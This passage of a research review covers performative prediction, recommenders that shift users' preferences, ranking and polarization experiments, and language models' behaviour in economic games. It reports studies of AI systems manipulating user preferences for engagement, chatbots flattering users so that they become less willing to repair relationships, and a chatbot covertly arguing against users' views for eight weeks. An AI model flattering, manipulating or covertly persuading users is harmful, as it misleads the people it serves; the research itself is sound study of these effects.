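When a forecast influences behaviour, a slightly false one can have a lower expected error than an accurate one. Suppose a group has a 70 percent chance of cooperating if the forecast is 70 percent, and each further percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 70 percent is stable because it matches the true chance. But announcing 77 percent raises the true chance to about 71 percent, which makes the outcome a little more certain and lowers the expected squared error from 0.210 to 0.207. If the stable forecast were 30 percent, the best forecast would be 23 percent.

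Chan (2022) proved in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that scoring rules that normally reward honest forecasts stop doing so when forecasts pull outcomes towards themselves, unless the true chance is exactly 0, 50 or 100 percent. The rules also fail to reward honesty when confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who is confidently predicted to win don't bother to vote. Chan calculated that penalties for misreporting bring the most rewarding forecast closer to the truth. Combining such penalties with a flat fee would make honesty the forecaster's best strategy, but Chan says it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm.

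Platforms could steer behaviour in cruder ways. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, suggest that a video service could reward creators for consistency to make their audiences more predictable, or recommend addictive videos to keep people watching. They do not report that any company has done either.

### From beliefs to preferences

In the forecasting examples, people's preferences stay the same, so a better forecast could undo the harm. Changed preferences are harder to reverse. If the 80 conditional cooperators came to feel a loss of 10 points instead of 12 from taking advantage of a cooperator, none of them would cooperate any more, and 10 percent would be the only forecast that came true. The basic theory cannot represent such a change, because it assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, whatever happened before.

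A recommender can increase engagement by changing users' preferences, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A platform may have more videos for one taste than for another, or people with strong tastes may click more. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement drove these tastes towards a single point. One that optimized only for the next click did so less strongly.

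As a remedy, the researchers estimated how tastes would have drifted if the recommendations had been random, and penalized the recommender for moving users away from that path. The penalized recommender manipulated the simulated users less and still kept them engaged. But these users followed a rule taken from earlier work, so the simulation shows that a recommender can exploit such a rule without showing that people follow it. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

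Designers usually model each person with one fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model reward functions that change over time, including changes the system itself causes. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but seeing it changes him so that each later one is worth +100. If showing him none is worth zero, two total zero and three total +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, much as a recommender maximises clicks, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

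They prove a theorem for a class of such cases in which a person can have two sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the person's average reward is eventually higher after the switch than it could ever have been otherwise, then every system that maximizes this sum and plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

The mathematics of Bob's story would be the same if he came to enjoy quarrelling with strangers or helping his neighbours. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the same influence can look desirable in a different story.

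Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though users later lose trust in its suggestions. A system that plans further ahead can account for this loss of trust, which was one reason YouTube experimented with longer horizons.

Designers could also have the system serve a person's initial preferences. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his tastes, it will keep him one. Asking him again every month may not help, because he will keep giving the same answer. This problem, called entrenchment, would also keep someone selfish if the system learned his preferences during a selfish period of his life.

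Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals for such systems and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious goal allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. Like the theorem, this comparison concerns imaginary people, and only experiments on real users can show how much feeds change what people care about.

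### How far a company can move its users

Hardt and colleagues call a company's ability to change its users' behaviour performative power, and define it as

P = the maximum, over the company's possible actions, of the average expected distance between users' current data and their data after the action

In the example with 100 people, the distance is 1 for each person who switches between cooperating and defecting. Starting from the 10 percent forecast, the platform could get 80 of the 100 to switch, so its power is 0.8.

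Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little power gains little from steering. Learning from past data instead of steering adds at most 4LP to its error, where P is its power and L measures how sensitive the error is to changes in the data. The theorem doesn't imply that a powerful company has much to gain. In the original example, the platform has a power of 0.8, yet steering would not improve its accuracy because both forecasts are equally accurate. The platform could make 80 people cooperate, but it has no reason to unless it has a goal besides accuracy.

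Researchers can estimate power by observing people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to rearrange search results. Consistently moving the top result down reduced its traffic by as much as 66 percent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine this finding with illustrative assumptions about where a shopping site's visitors come from, and calculate that a search engine could control about 30 percent of the site's traffic. But this is evidence about where people click, and how they treat one another may be much harder to change.

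### What weakens the loop

A company has less power to change its users' behaviour when they have good alternatives. Hardt and colleagues model users who make an effort to qualify for a service, such as a video maker who changes her videos to rank higher. She will make no more effort than the service is worth to her over her next best option. A company has more power if it can set a separate rule for each user, because it can then push each one to that limit. If two companies compete with identical services, the power of each can fall to zero.

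These theorems apply to users who compare offers and switch freely. Bursztyn and colleagues' findings suggest that a student whose friends are all on TikTok can't do that.

Competition may also fail to improve the outcome. Hardt and colleagues show that the market approaches a stable model as many similar companies divide the users among themselves. In the example with 100 people, both 10 and 90 percent are stable. A hundred small forecasters who all learned from the same distrustful period could publish 10 percent as confidently as a monopolist, and none could change much by publishing 90.

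Companies that retrain their models at the same time can also destabilise one another. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) tabulate how strongly each company's model can shift the best model for itself and for every other company. From this table they calculate the factor by which a disturbance can grow each round as it spreads among the companies. They prove that retraining settles if this factor is below 1. For a single company, this condition matches that of Perdomo and colleagues.

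For example, suppose that each of two forecasters shifts its own next forecast by 0.6 points for every point it changes the current one. Either one's forecasts would settle if it were the only forecaster. But if each also shifts the other's next forecast by 0.6 points, a one-point rise in both forecasts becomes a 1.2-point rise in the next round, and the forecasts are no longer guaranteed to settle.

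Another remedy is to keep predictions private, but this works only if the predictions affect people by changing what they believe. The 80 conditional cooperators can't react to a forecast they never see. A feed's prediction that a user will click on an insult affects her even if she never sees the prediction, because the feed selects what to show her based on it.

Outside information can help people resist a bad forecast, but perhaps not for long. Suppose that 40 of the 80 ignore the platform and expect 90 percent cooperation, as they are used to. After a forecast of 10 percent, 50 people still cooperate. But the 40 will soon notice that only half of their partners cooperate, which is also below the 5/7 threshold. To keep resisting the forecast, they would have to learn what the others would do if those others expected more cooperation, which is what the Zurich experimenters asked their participants.

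The platform has a similar problem if its data come from only one kind of situation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and describes loops in which a model's decisions determine what data it gets later. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Similarly, a feed that shows requests for help only to users predicted to be generous will never produce data on which of the others would have helped.

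More varied data can break this pattern. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier models, not just the latest. But settling isn't enough in the example of the 100 people. If the platform averaged data from a 10 percent period and a 90 percent period, it would forecast 50 percent and the 80 would defect. It has to record which forecast it published each time so that it can learn how people respond to forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods for this, which work best if the platform has varied its forecasts at random.

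A platform that knows how people respond can publish what they would do under different conditions instead of a single number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the number of cases in an epidemic with social distancing and without it. Such a forecast can be correct whichever policy the government then chooses. For the 100 people, the platform could announce that 90 will cooperate if most expect cooperation and 10 if most don't. Góis and colleagues warn that people may ignore such a complicated message. But the 80 could learn from it that most of the people defecting around them would rather cooperate, which they could not learn from a correct forecast of 10 percent.

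## What feeds, chatbots and automated managers do to users' concern for others

The entrenchment claim is that a system treats people as selfish, makes selfish behaviour more common or hides the alternative, and then learns from the result. The forecasting example can't show whether this happens to real people, because its 100 people are invented and react as their inventor decided. Researchers have tested parts of this loop on people who use social media feeds and chatbots, and on workers with automated managers. Most of them measured anger, hostility or satisfaction, which are poor substitutes for selfishness, since someone who loathes the other political party may still be generous to her neighbours.

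### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for the user, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. People choose whom to follow, so a difference between the two sets shows what the ranking added to their own choices. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

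The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking kept people on the site longer. For politics, then, the ranking seems to have given users tweets that kept them reading, even though they liked those tweets less.

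Asking users what they want did not solve the problem. The researchers built a third feed from the tweets each user most wanted to see, and it was less angry. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with more posts might do better. Even with twenty, hostility fell sharply when the researchers chose the least hostile of the tweets a user liked equally, and this did not give users more tweets from their own side.

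The audit recorded people's reactions to individual tweets right after they read them. It doesn't show whether the feelings lasted, and it didn't measure generosity.

### Whether likes teach people to be angry

A ranking could have a more lasting effect by changing what people post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, a 2021 paper by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues, argued that likes and shares teach people to express outrage. Someone whose angry post wins approval will write more angry posts, which gives the ranking more of them to choose from. Milli and colleagues point out that their audit would miss this. If users have already learned to write what the ranking rewards, the chronological feed is angrier too, and comparing the two feeds understates the ranking's effect.

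It's not clear that this feedback loop makes anyone more selfish. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of how the internet affects moral psychology, describes compassion for victims and punishment of wrongdoers as old human responses that online life disrupts. Outrage can express both. A woman who risks a quarrel by condemning the mistreatment of a stranger is acting somewhat like the judges in Gerlach's experiment who paid £2 to correct an unfair offer. But researchers who only count angry posts can't distinguish her from someone who risks nothing and is showing off to followers.

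Outrage could reduce cooperation more directly by changing what people expect of others. In 2023, Brady and colleagues reported that readers see more outrage in social media posts than the writers feel, and that this inflates readers' beliefs about how hostile groups are to one another. A conditional cooperator who reads such posts may come to expect others to defect, and so defect herself.

### Six months with a different feed

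The largest test of alternative rankings is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) and altered their feeds through a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Chance decided whether each person kept the usual feed or got one of five new ones:

- One moved posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning towards the top.
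- Another did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage down.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.
- The last added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

The researchers' main analysis pooled all five.

| Outcome | Effect of the new feeds |
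|---|---|
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Trust in people generally, out of 100 | +1.7 points |
| Empathy with the other party | No clear effect |
| Support for political violence | No clear effect |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.04 standard deviations |
| Daily time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Daily time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
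| Daily time on X | +0.32 minutes |

The gap in warmth measures affective polarization, which means liking one's own party and disliking the other. The gap fell partly because people felt warmer towards their opponents and partly because they felt cooler towards their allies. On the full index of polarization, the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations.

None of these outcomes measures selfishness, but the question about whether most people can be trusted comes close to measuring one of its causes. The answer resembles the conditional cooperator's estimate p of the probability that her partner will cooperate. If everyone's p rose by 0.017, and estimates had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, fewer than two in a hundred people would cross the 5/7 threshold and start to cooperate. Even this small effect is uncertain, because trust was one of many outcomes and the result was only just statistically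 significant. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that the new feeds affected who dropped out.

Stray and colleagues summarize earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. Several teams worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to put feeds in chronological order, remove reshared posts or show less from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) moved X users between the ranked and chronological feeds, which had some effect on political opinions but none on polarization. By contrast, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that showing X users fewer hostile posts for ten days narrowed the gap in warmth by about 2.1 points. Targeting hostility itself may matter, although in Stray and colleagues'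 study, adding news reduced polarization about as much as pushing outrage down.

All these field experiments are limited as tests of entrenchment because they changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends and favourite accounts went on posting as before. If a platform sent the optimistic forecast from the earlier example to just one of the 100 players, she would cooperate, meet mostly defectors and soon stop. A change that reached everybody could have a much larger effect, good or bad. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect because writers would also adapt to what the new ranking rewards, but their design couldn't test that.

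In their results, the feed with added news was among the best at reducing polarization, but its users reported experiences 0.07 standard deviations worse. A company that chose its ranking by satisfaction scores would drop this feed and unintentionally lose the reduction in polarization. Reducing polarization doesn't have to make users less satisfied, though, since the feed that ranked outrage lower also reduced polarization without clearly lowering satisfaction.

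### Chatbots that take the user's side

A feed mostly shows people what strangers have written, while a chatbot can comment on a user's own behavior, such as how she treated her sister. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of chatbots' flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested eleven language models available by the summer of 2025 and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average. Newer models may flatter people more or less.

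The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being one of those Reddit writers and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table gives the effect of the flattering replies, compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

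| | Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

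The effects were smallest in the live chat, where people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them. The chat is still the best guide to ordinary use, and flattering replies there reduced willingness to repair the relationship by about 10 percent. Participants who considered imagined quarrels also wrote messages to the other person. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

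These experiments can't show that flattery made people less considerate than they would have been without a chatbot. In the live chat, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The critical chatbot may therefore have produced much of the difference. Comparing the Community Game with the Wall Street Game raised the same problem. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

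It is also unclear whether anyone's motives changed. A person who thinks she did nothing wrong has little reason to apologize, however much she cares about her sister. People felt much more strongly that they were right, which suggests that the flattery mainly changed their beliefs. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may have led users to think and care less about that person. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the effect could have faded within a day.

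The ratings in the last two rows of the table matter because developers can train chatbots on them. Even if only 55 percent of raters prefer the reply that takes the user's side, training pushes the chatbot towards that kind of reply in every quarrel it hears about. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already. But training on users' own ratings seems more likely to produce flattery than training on the judgement of outsiders. Cheng's participants were rating advice about their own behaviour, or imagined that they were, whereas a paid rater usually reads about somebody else's quarrel. The Reddit voters were also outsiders, and they were willing to tell writers that they had behaved badly.

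### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Many small influences could add up to a large one if people talk to a chatbot every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 people using a chatbot the researchers had built. After a month of normal use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some participants' opinions of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

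The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Although the researchers added prompts about the economy to the platform, 40 percent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Repetition didn't seem to strengthen the effect either. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect.

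The result counts against the idea that any slant in a daily chatbot will slowly reshape its users, although it concerns opinions about basic income rather than selfishness. Flattery is more worrying than covert argument for two reasons. First, a chatbot can take the user's side whenever she talks about her life, but it can argue about basic income only when the conversation gives it an opening. Second, people in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, while Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to use the flattering chatbot again. Competition between companies should therefore discourage hidden persuasion against users' views and encourage flattery.

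Velez and colleagues also have some evidence on how long the effect of a direct conversation can last. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented an unusually favourable view of social media to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect of flattery about a quarrel lasted as long, it could easily persist past the best time to apologise.

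Chatbots can also make people more generous. In the last experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children. The donors may not have become kinder, since a good fundraiser can get money even from people who aren't especially kind. But the result shows that a chatbot's effect on generosity depends on what its developers set it to do.

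### Managers made of software

In Ghoshal's loop, controls designed for untrustworthy employees reduce the other employees' goodwill toward the employer. Companies now use software to rate workers and plan their shifts. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, reports five studies of whether this affects how workers treat one another. The studies covered 3,153 people and used both experiments and data from real workplaces. According to a summary by Wharton Human-AI Research, workers under algorithmic management were less willing to help their colleagues than workers under human managers. Willingness to help is much closer to social preferences than anger or polarization is, so this finding is the nearest AI parallel to crowding out.

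Whether a manager's use of an algorithm makes workers less helpful seems to depend on the task. In one experiment that TUM School of Management (2024) describes, people read about a workplace where a manager either worked alone or used an algorithm. The algorithm reduced willingness to help when the manager used it to evaluate performance, but not when the manager used it to plan schedules.

According to HackerNoon's *the human toll of algorithmic management when machines manage*, Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, meaning that workers come to see their colleagues more as tools than as people with feelings. This mechanism differs from the one in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, which was a sense of being distrusted.

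A simpler explanation for workers helping each other less under an algorithm is that they expect it to count only their own output. A human manager may notice that someone spent an hour training a new colleague, but software that counts parcels records only that the person handled none. Workers who expect this have a new reason not to help, even if they care about their colleagues as much as before. Employers could test this explanation by having the software record help and checking whether workers then help as much as they do under a human manager.

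Another experiment on automated evaluation fits crowding out less well. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues had 1,491 American volunteers write fundraising messages for an anti-hunger charity. They randomly varied whether a person or an AI evaluated the messages, and whether volunteers could earn money for good ones. Evaluation by AI reduced effort by 11 to 14 percent among the less committed volunteers, whereas Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model predicts the largest losses among the most public-spirited people. Perhaps the less committed volunteers had been writing partly for a human reader's appreciation. The experiment measured effort on one short task, so it doesn't show how volunteers would behave after months of automated feedback.

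Software may provoke less resentment than a human boss. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 percent, yet workers stayed as motivated as before and thought their treatment no less fair. They reacted less emotionally to a bad rating from an AI than to one from a person. Ghoshal's loop depends on resentment, so this result suggests that automation could weaken the loop. But the experiment didn't measure whether workers helped one another, so it doesn't contradict Granulo and colleagues.

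### The missing part of the loop

None of these studies shows a system that assumed people were selfish, made them measurably more selfish and then learned from the change. Cheng and colleagues come closest, showing that flattery leaves people less willing to repair a relationship than criticism does, and that people rate flattery higher. But the researchers told their chatbots what attitude to take. They didn't train a new model on the ratings and test whether it made the next users even less willing to repair relationships. Their flattering chatbot also assumed that users were right, not that they were selfish.

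Cheng and colleagues cite Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) as evidence that AI can entrench people's biases through feedback loops. Glickman and Sharot studied perceptual, emotional and social judgements, not what people will give up for others.

Feed platforms do learn continually from users' behaviour, so that part of the loop exists, but the audits and field experiments measured hostility and trust and never had users divide money with a stranger. Granulo and colleagues measured something close to selfishness, but they studied how workers respond to algorithms without studying how the algorithms respond in turn. Only Hackenburg and colleagues counted money that people gave away, and in their experiment the AI increased the amount.

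## Language models as economic agents and as models of people

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that includes textbooks and exam answers explaining why a rational player defects. They could therefore bring the assumption of self-interest to people who have never taken an economics course. Users ask them for advice and let them buy things and negotiate, and some researchers use them in place of human participants. Training on descriptions of self-interested behavior doesn't necessarily make a language model behave that way, and in most comparisons so far, language models have been more cooperative than people.

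### Training a model to reason like an economist

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model extra training on economics. They first trained it on 868 worked solutions to problems on topics such as behavioural biases and repeated games, then on 1,800 problems with a reward for each correct answer. Its accuracy on 300 new problems rose from 48 to 63 percent.

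The researchers then had the model play ten games against itself, 20 times each, although its training had included no actual play. They counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player could do better by changing only her own. The share of equilibrium results rose from 59 to 69 percent. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the increase is about 4 points, so the increase probably wasn't due to chance. But two games account for about three-quarters of the net increase, and equilibrium play became rarer in two others.

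A model that plays equilibrium strategies more often isn't necessarily more selfish. In a stag hunt, where two hunters catch the stag only if both take part, cooperating is also an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, and the model reached it 95 percent of the time before the training and 100 percent afterwards. The study is good evidence that training on economics problems can improve a model's play in unfamiliar games. It can't show whether the same training would make a cooperative model selfish, because this model rarely cooperated to begin with.

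Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started from a much more cooperative model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made two versions by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. One version was meant to be Homo economicus. The other was meant to be homo moralis, a type from economic theory who also asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does:

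value of a strategy = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The weight κ is zero for Homo economicus, and Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5 for Homo moralis. They trained each version on 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one of these games, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. A player is equally likely to move first or second, and expects a third of first movers to cooperate. A second player who repays cooperation instead of exploiting it loses 9 points, which averages about 1.5 points per game once the chance of being in that position is included. But if both players would open with cooperation and repay it, they get 81 each, whereas if both would open with cooperation and exploit it, they average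 62. Homo economicus defects because he considers only the loss of 1.5 points, while Homo moralis cooperates because she gives equal weight to the gain of 19.

Lu and colleagues tested both versions in three games and compared them with the original GPT-4o and with 112 people from an earlier experiment that used the same payoffs:

| | People | GPT-4o | Trained as Homo economicus | Trained as homo moralis |
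|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: repays cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: gives some back | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
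| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The Homo economicus version never reciprocated cooperation. But it always cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting would have earned it more, given its own estimate of what others would do. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from their training examples, in many of which cooperating first was profitable.

The Homo economicus version's self-interest also carried over poorly to the other games. A selfish player in the trust game gives nothing back, but this version gave some back more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, it always rejected an offer of 15 points out of 100, even though rejecting it left the model with only 10. The original GPT-4o accepted that offer 54 percent of the time. The Homo moralis version also departed from its theory, which predicts that a player will offer an unequal split and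 accept any offer. Fine-tuning clearly changed the model's behavior but did not make it consistently self-interested.

Students at Santa Clara also applied a short lesson in self-interest to a game that the lesson hadn't covered. Their comparison with fine-tuned models is loose, because fine-tuning adjusts a model until it reproduces the given answers, whereas the students could ignore the lesson and were deciding about real money.

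A less cooperative model can be better for third parties, such as customers who pay more when sellers cooperate on prices. Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices as two competing sellers. When the instructions hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the Homo economicus version charged less, and the homo moralis version charged least.

### Which way models lean

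In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated about three times as often as people did. People cooperated more when cooperation paid better, but GPT-4o's behavior hardly changed with the payoffs.

Older models also mostly divided money more fairly and cooperated more than people did. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in games. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, against 37 percent for people. The list relies largely on the studies' abstracts, so it is better evidence of the direction of the differences than of their size.

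According to Teo, models retrieve the textbook solution from their training texts, while people fall short of it because their capacity to calculate is limited. This could explain why models play some strategic games more skilfully than people, but not why they give more than people in the dictator game, where the textbook solution is to give nothing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of this generosity inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. As dictator, the model gave away 46 percent of its money on average, compared with about 28 percent for people in earlier experiments. When its instructions described it as selfish, it still gave 22 percent.

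The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, some with a recognizable meaning. They compared the activity under generous and selfish instructions and picked out the 2,048 patterns that differed most, about 0.02 percent of the total. Some of these patterns were more active in tasks that require explicit reasoning. The researchers then kept the generous instructions but set those patterns to their values under the selfish ones, and giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. The same change to a random set of the other patterns reduced giving by only 0.6 points. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the instructions stayed the same and only the internal activity changed.

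Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences into a single adjustment that could push the model towards generosity or selfishness. It worked in other games too. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16 percent of its money, compared with 43 percent after a push towards generosity and 3 percent after a push towards selfishness. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment wasn't simply raising or lowering every number.

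The 16 percent is surprising because people usually send about half of their money in trust games. The same model is more generous than people when it divides money but less trusting when it invests, so a single game is a poor guide to how it behaves in general.

Differences between models are even larger. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved much alike when competing and when coordinating with others, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

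The human figure of 37 percent lies near the middle of this range, but it comes from one-shot games, while the models mostly played ten rounds. The last round allows a fairer comparison, because nobody can retaliate after it. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, much as a selfish player protecting his reputation would. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

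Claude Opus 4.6 resembles a conditional cooperator. It cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner defected. Its overall cooperation rate therefore depends on its partners. This makes Affonso's ranking less exact than it looks, because nine of the larger models faced only partners with fixed strategies, once for each combination, while the other sixteen also played one another.

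Affonso suggests that models have similar strategic skill because they learn from similar texts, and differ in cooperation because developers train them differently afterwards. The data fit this explanation but can't prove it. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. If Affonso is right, the economics in the training texts matters less than how each company trains its models afterwards.

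Training for reasoning may be part of what companies do differently. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models built for science and coding, almost never cooperated and expected little cooperation from others. The two models behaved like Homo economicus without special training in economics. But reasoning ability can't be the whole explanation, since some very capable models in Affonso's study cooperated readily.

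These tendencies also change quickly. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Over a similar period, it rose from 8 to 57 percent in Google's Flash series. These figures may not hold for the newer models released since.

### What models expect of people

A model that acts generously can still predict that people will be selfish, and its predictions matter more when it gives advice. The best-known evidence is about rationality rather than selfishness. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a perfectly rational player, by the paper's definition, takes it, but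 a cautious person may prefer the $5.

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the option that paid more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that option, but only 0.61 with what people chose. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what the human participants chose.

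People make a similar mistake about one another. Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer what someone wanted from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Models may have learned this assumption from human writing, from which authors and editors have usually removed the worst errors in logic.

Each gamble affected only the chooser's own money, so these results don't show that models predict that people will be selfish. A later test with a different game also measured reasoning rather than selfishness. In a "beauty contest", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33, one who expects others to reason that way picks 22, and so on down to zero. Teo cites a 2025 study in which models' play was more sophisticated than people's had been. The models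 may have overestimated how much their opponents would reason, or just given the textbook answer.

Lu and colleagues' experiment is more informative about selfishness because they also asked both models and people to predict what the other player would do. GPT-4o predicted that 67 percent of players would repay cooperation, but only 31 percent of people did. It also predicted that 33 percent would cooperate with someone who had just defected, but only 6 percent did. The human participants' predictions were much closer, at 28 and 11 percent. GPT-4o therefore overestimated how cooperative others would be, at least if it interpreted "another participant" as a person. The low predictions from o3-mini and o4-mini show that models can also underestimate cooperation.

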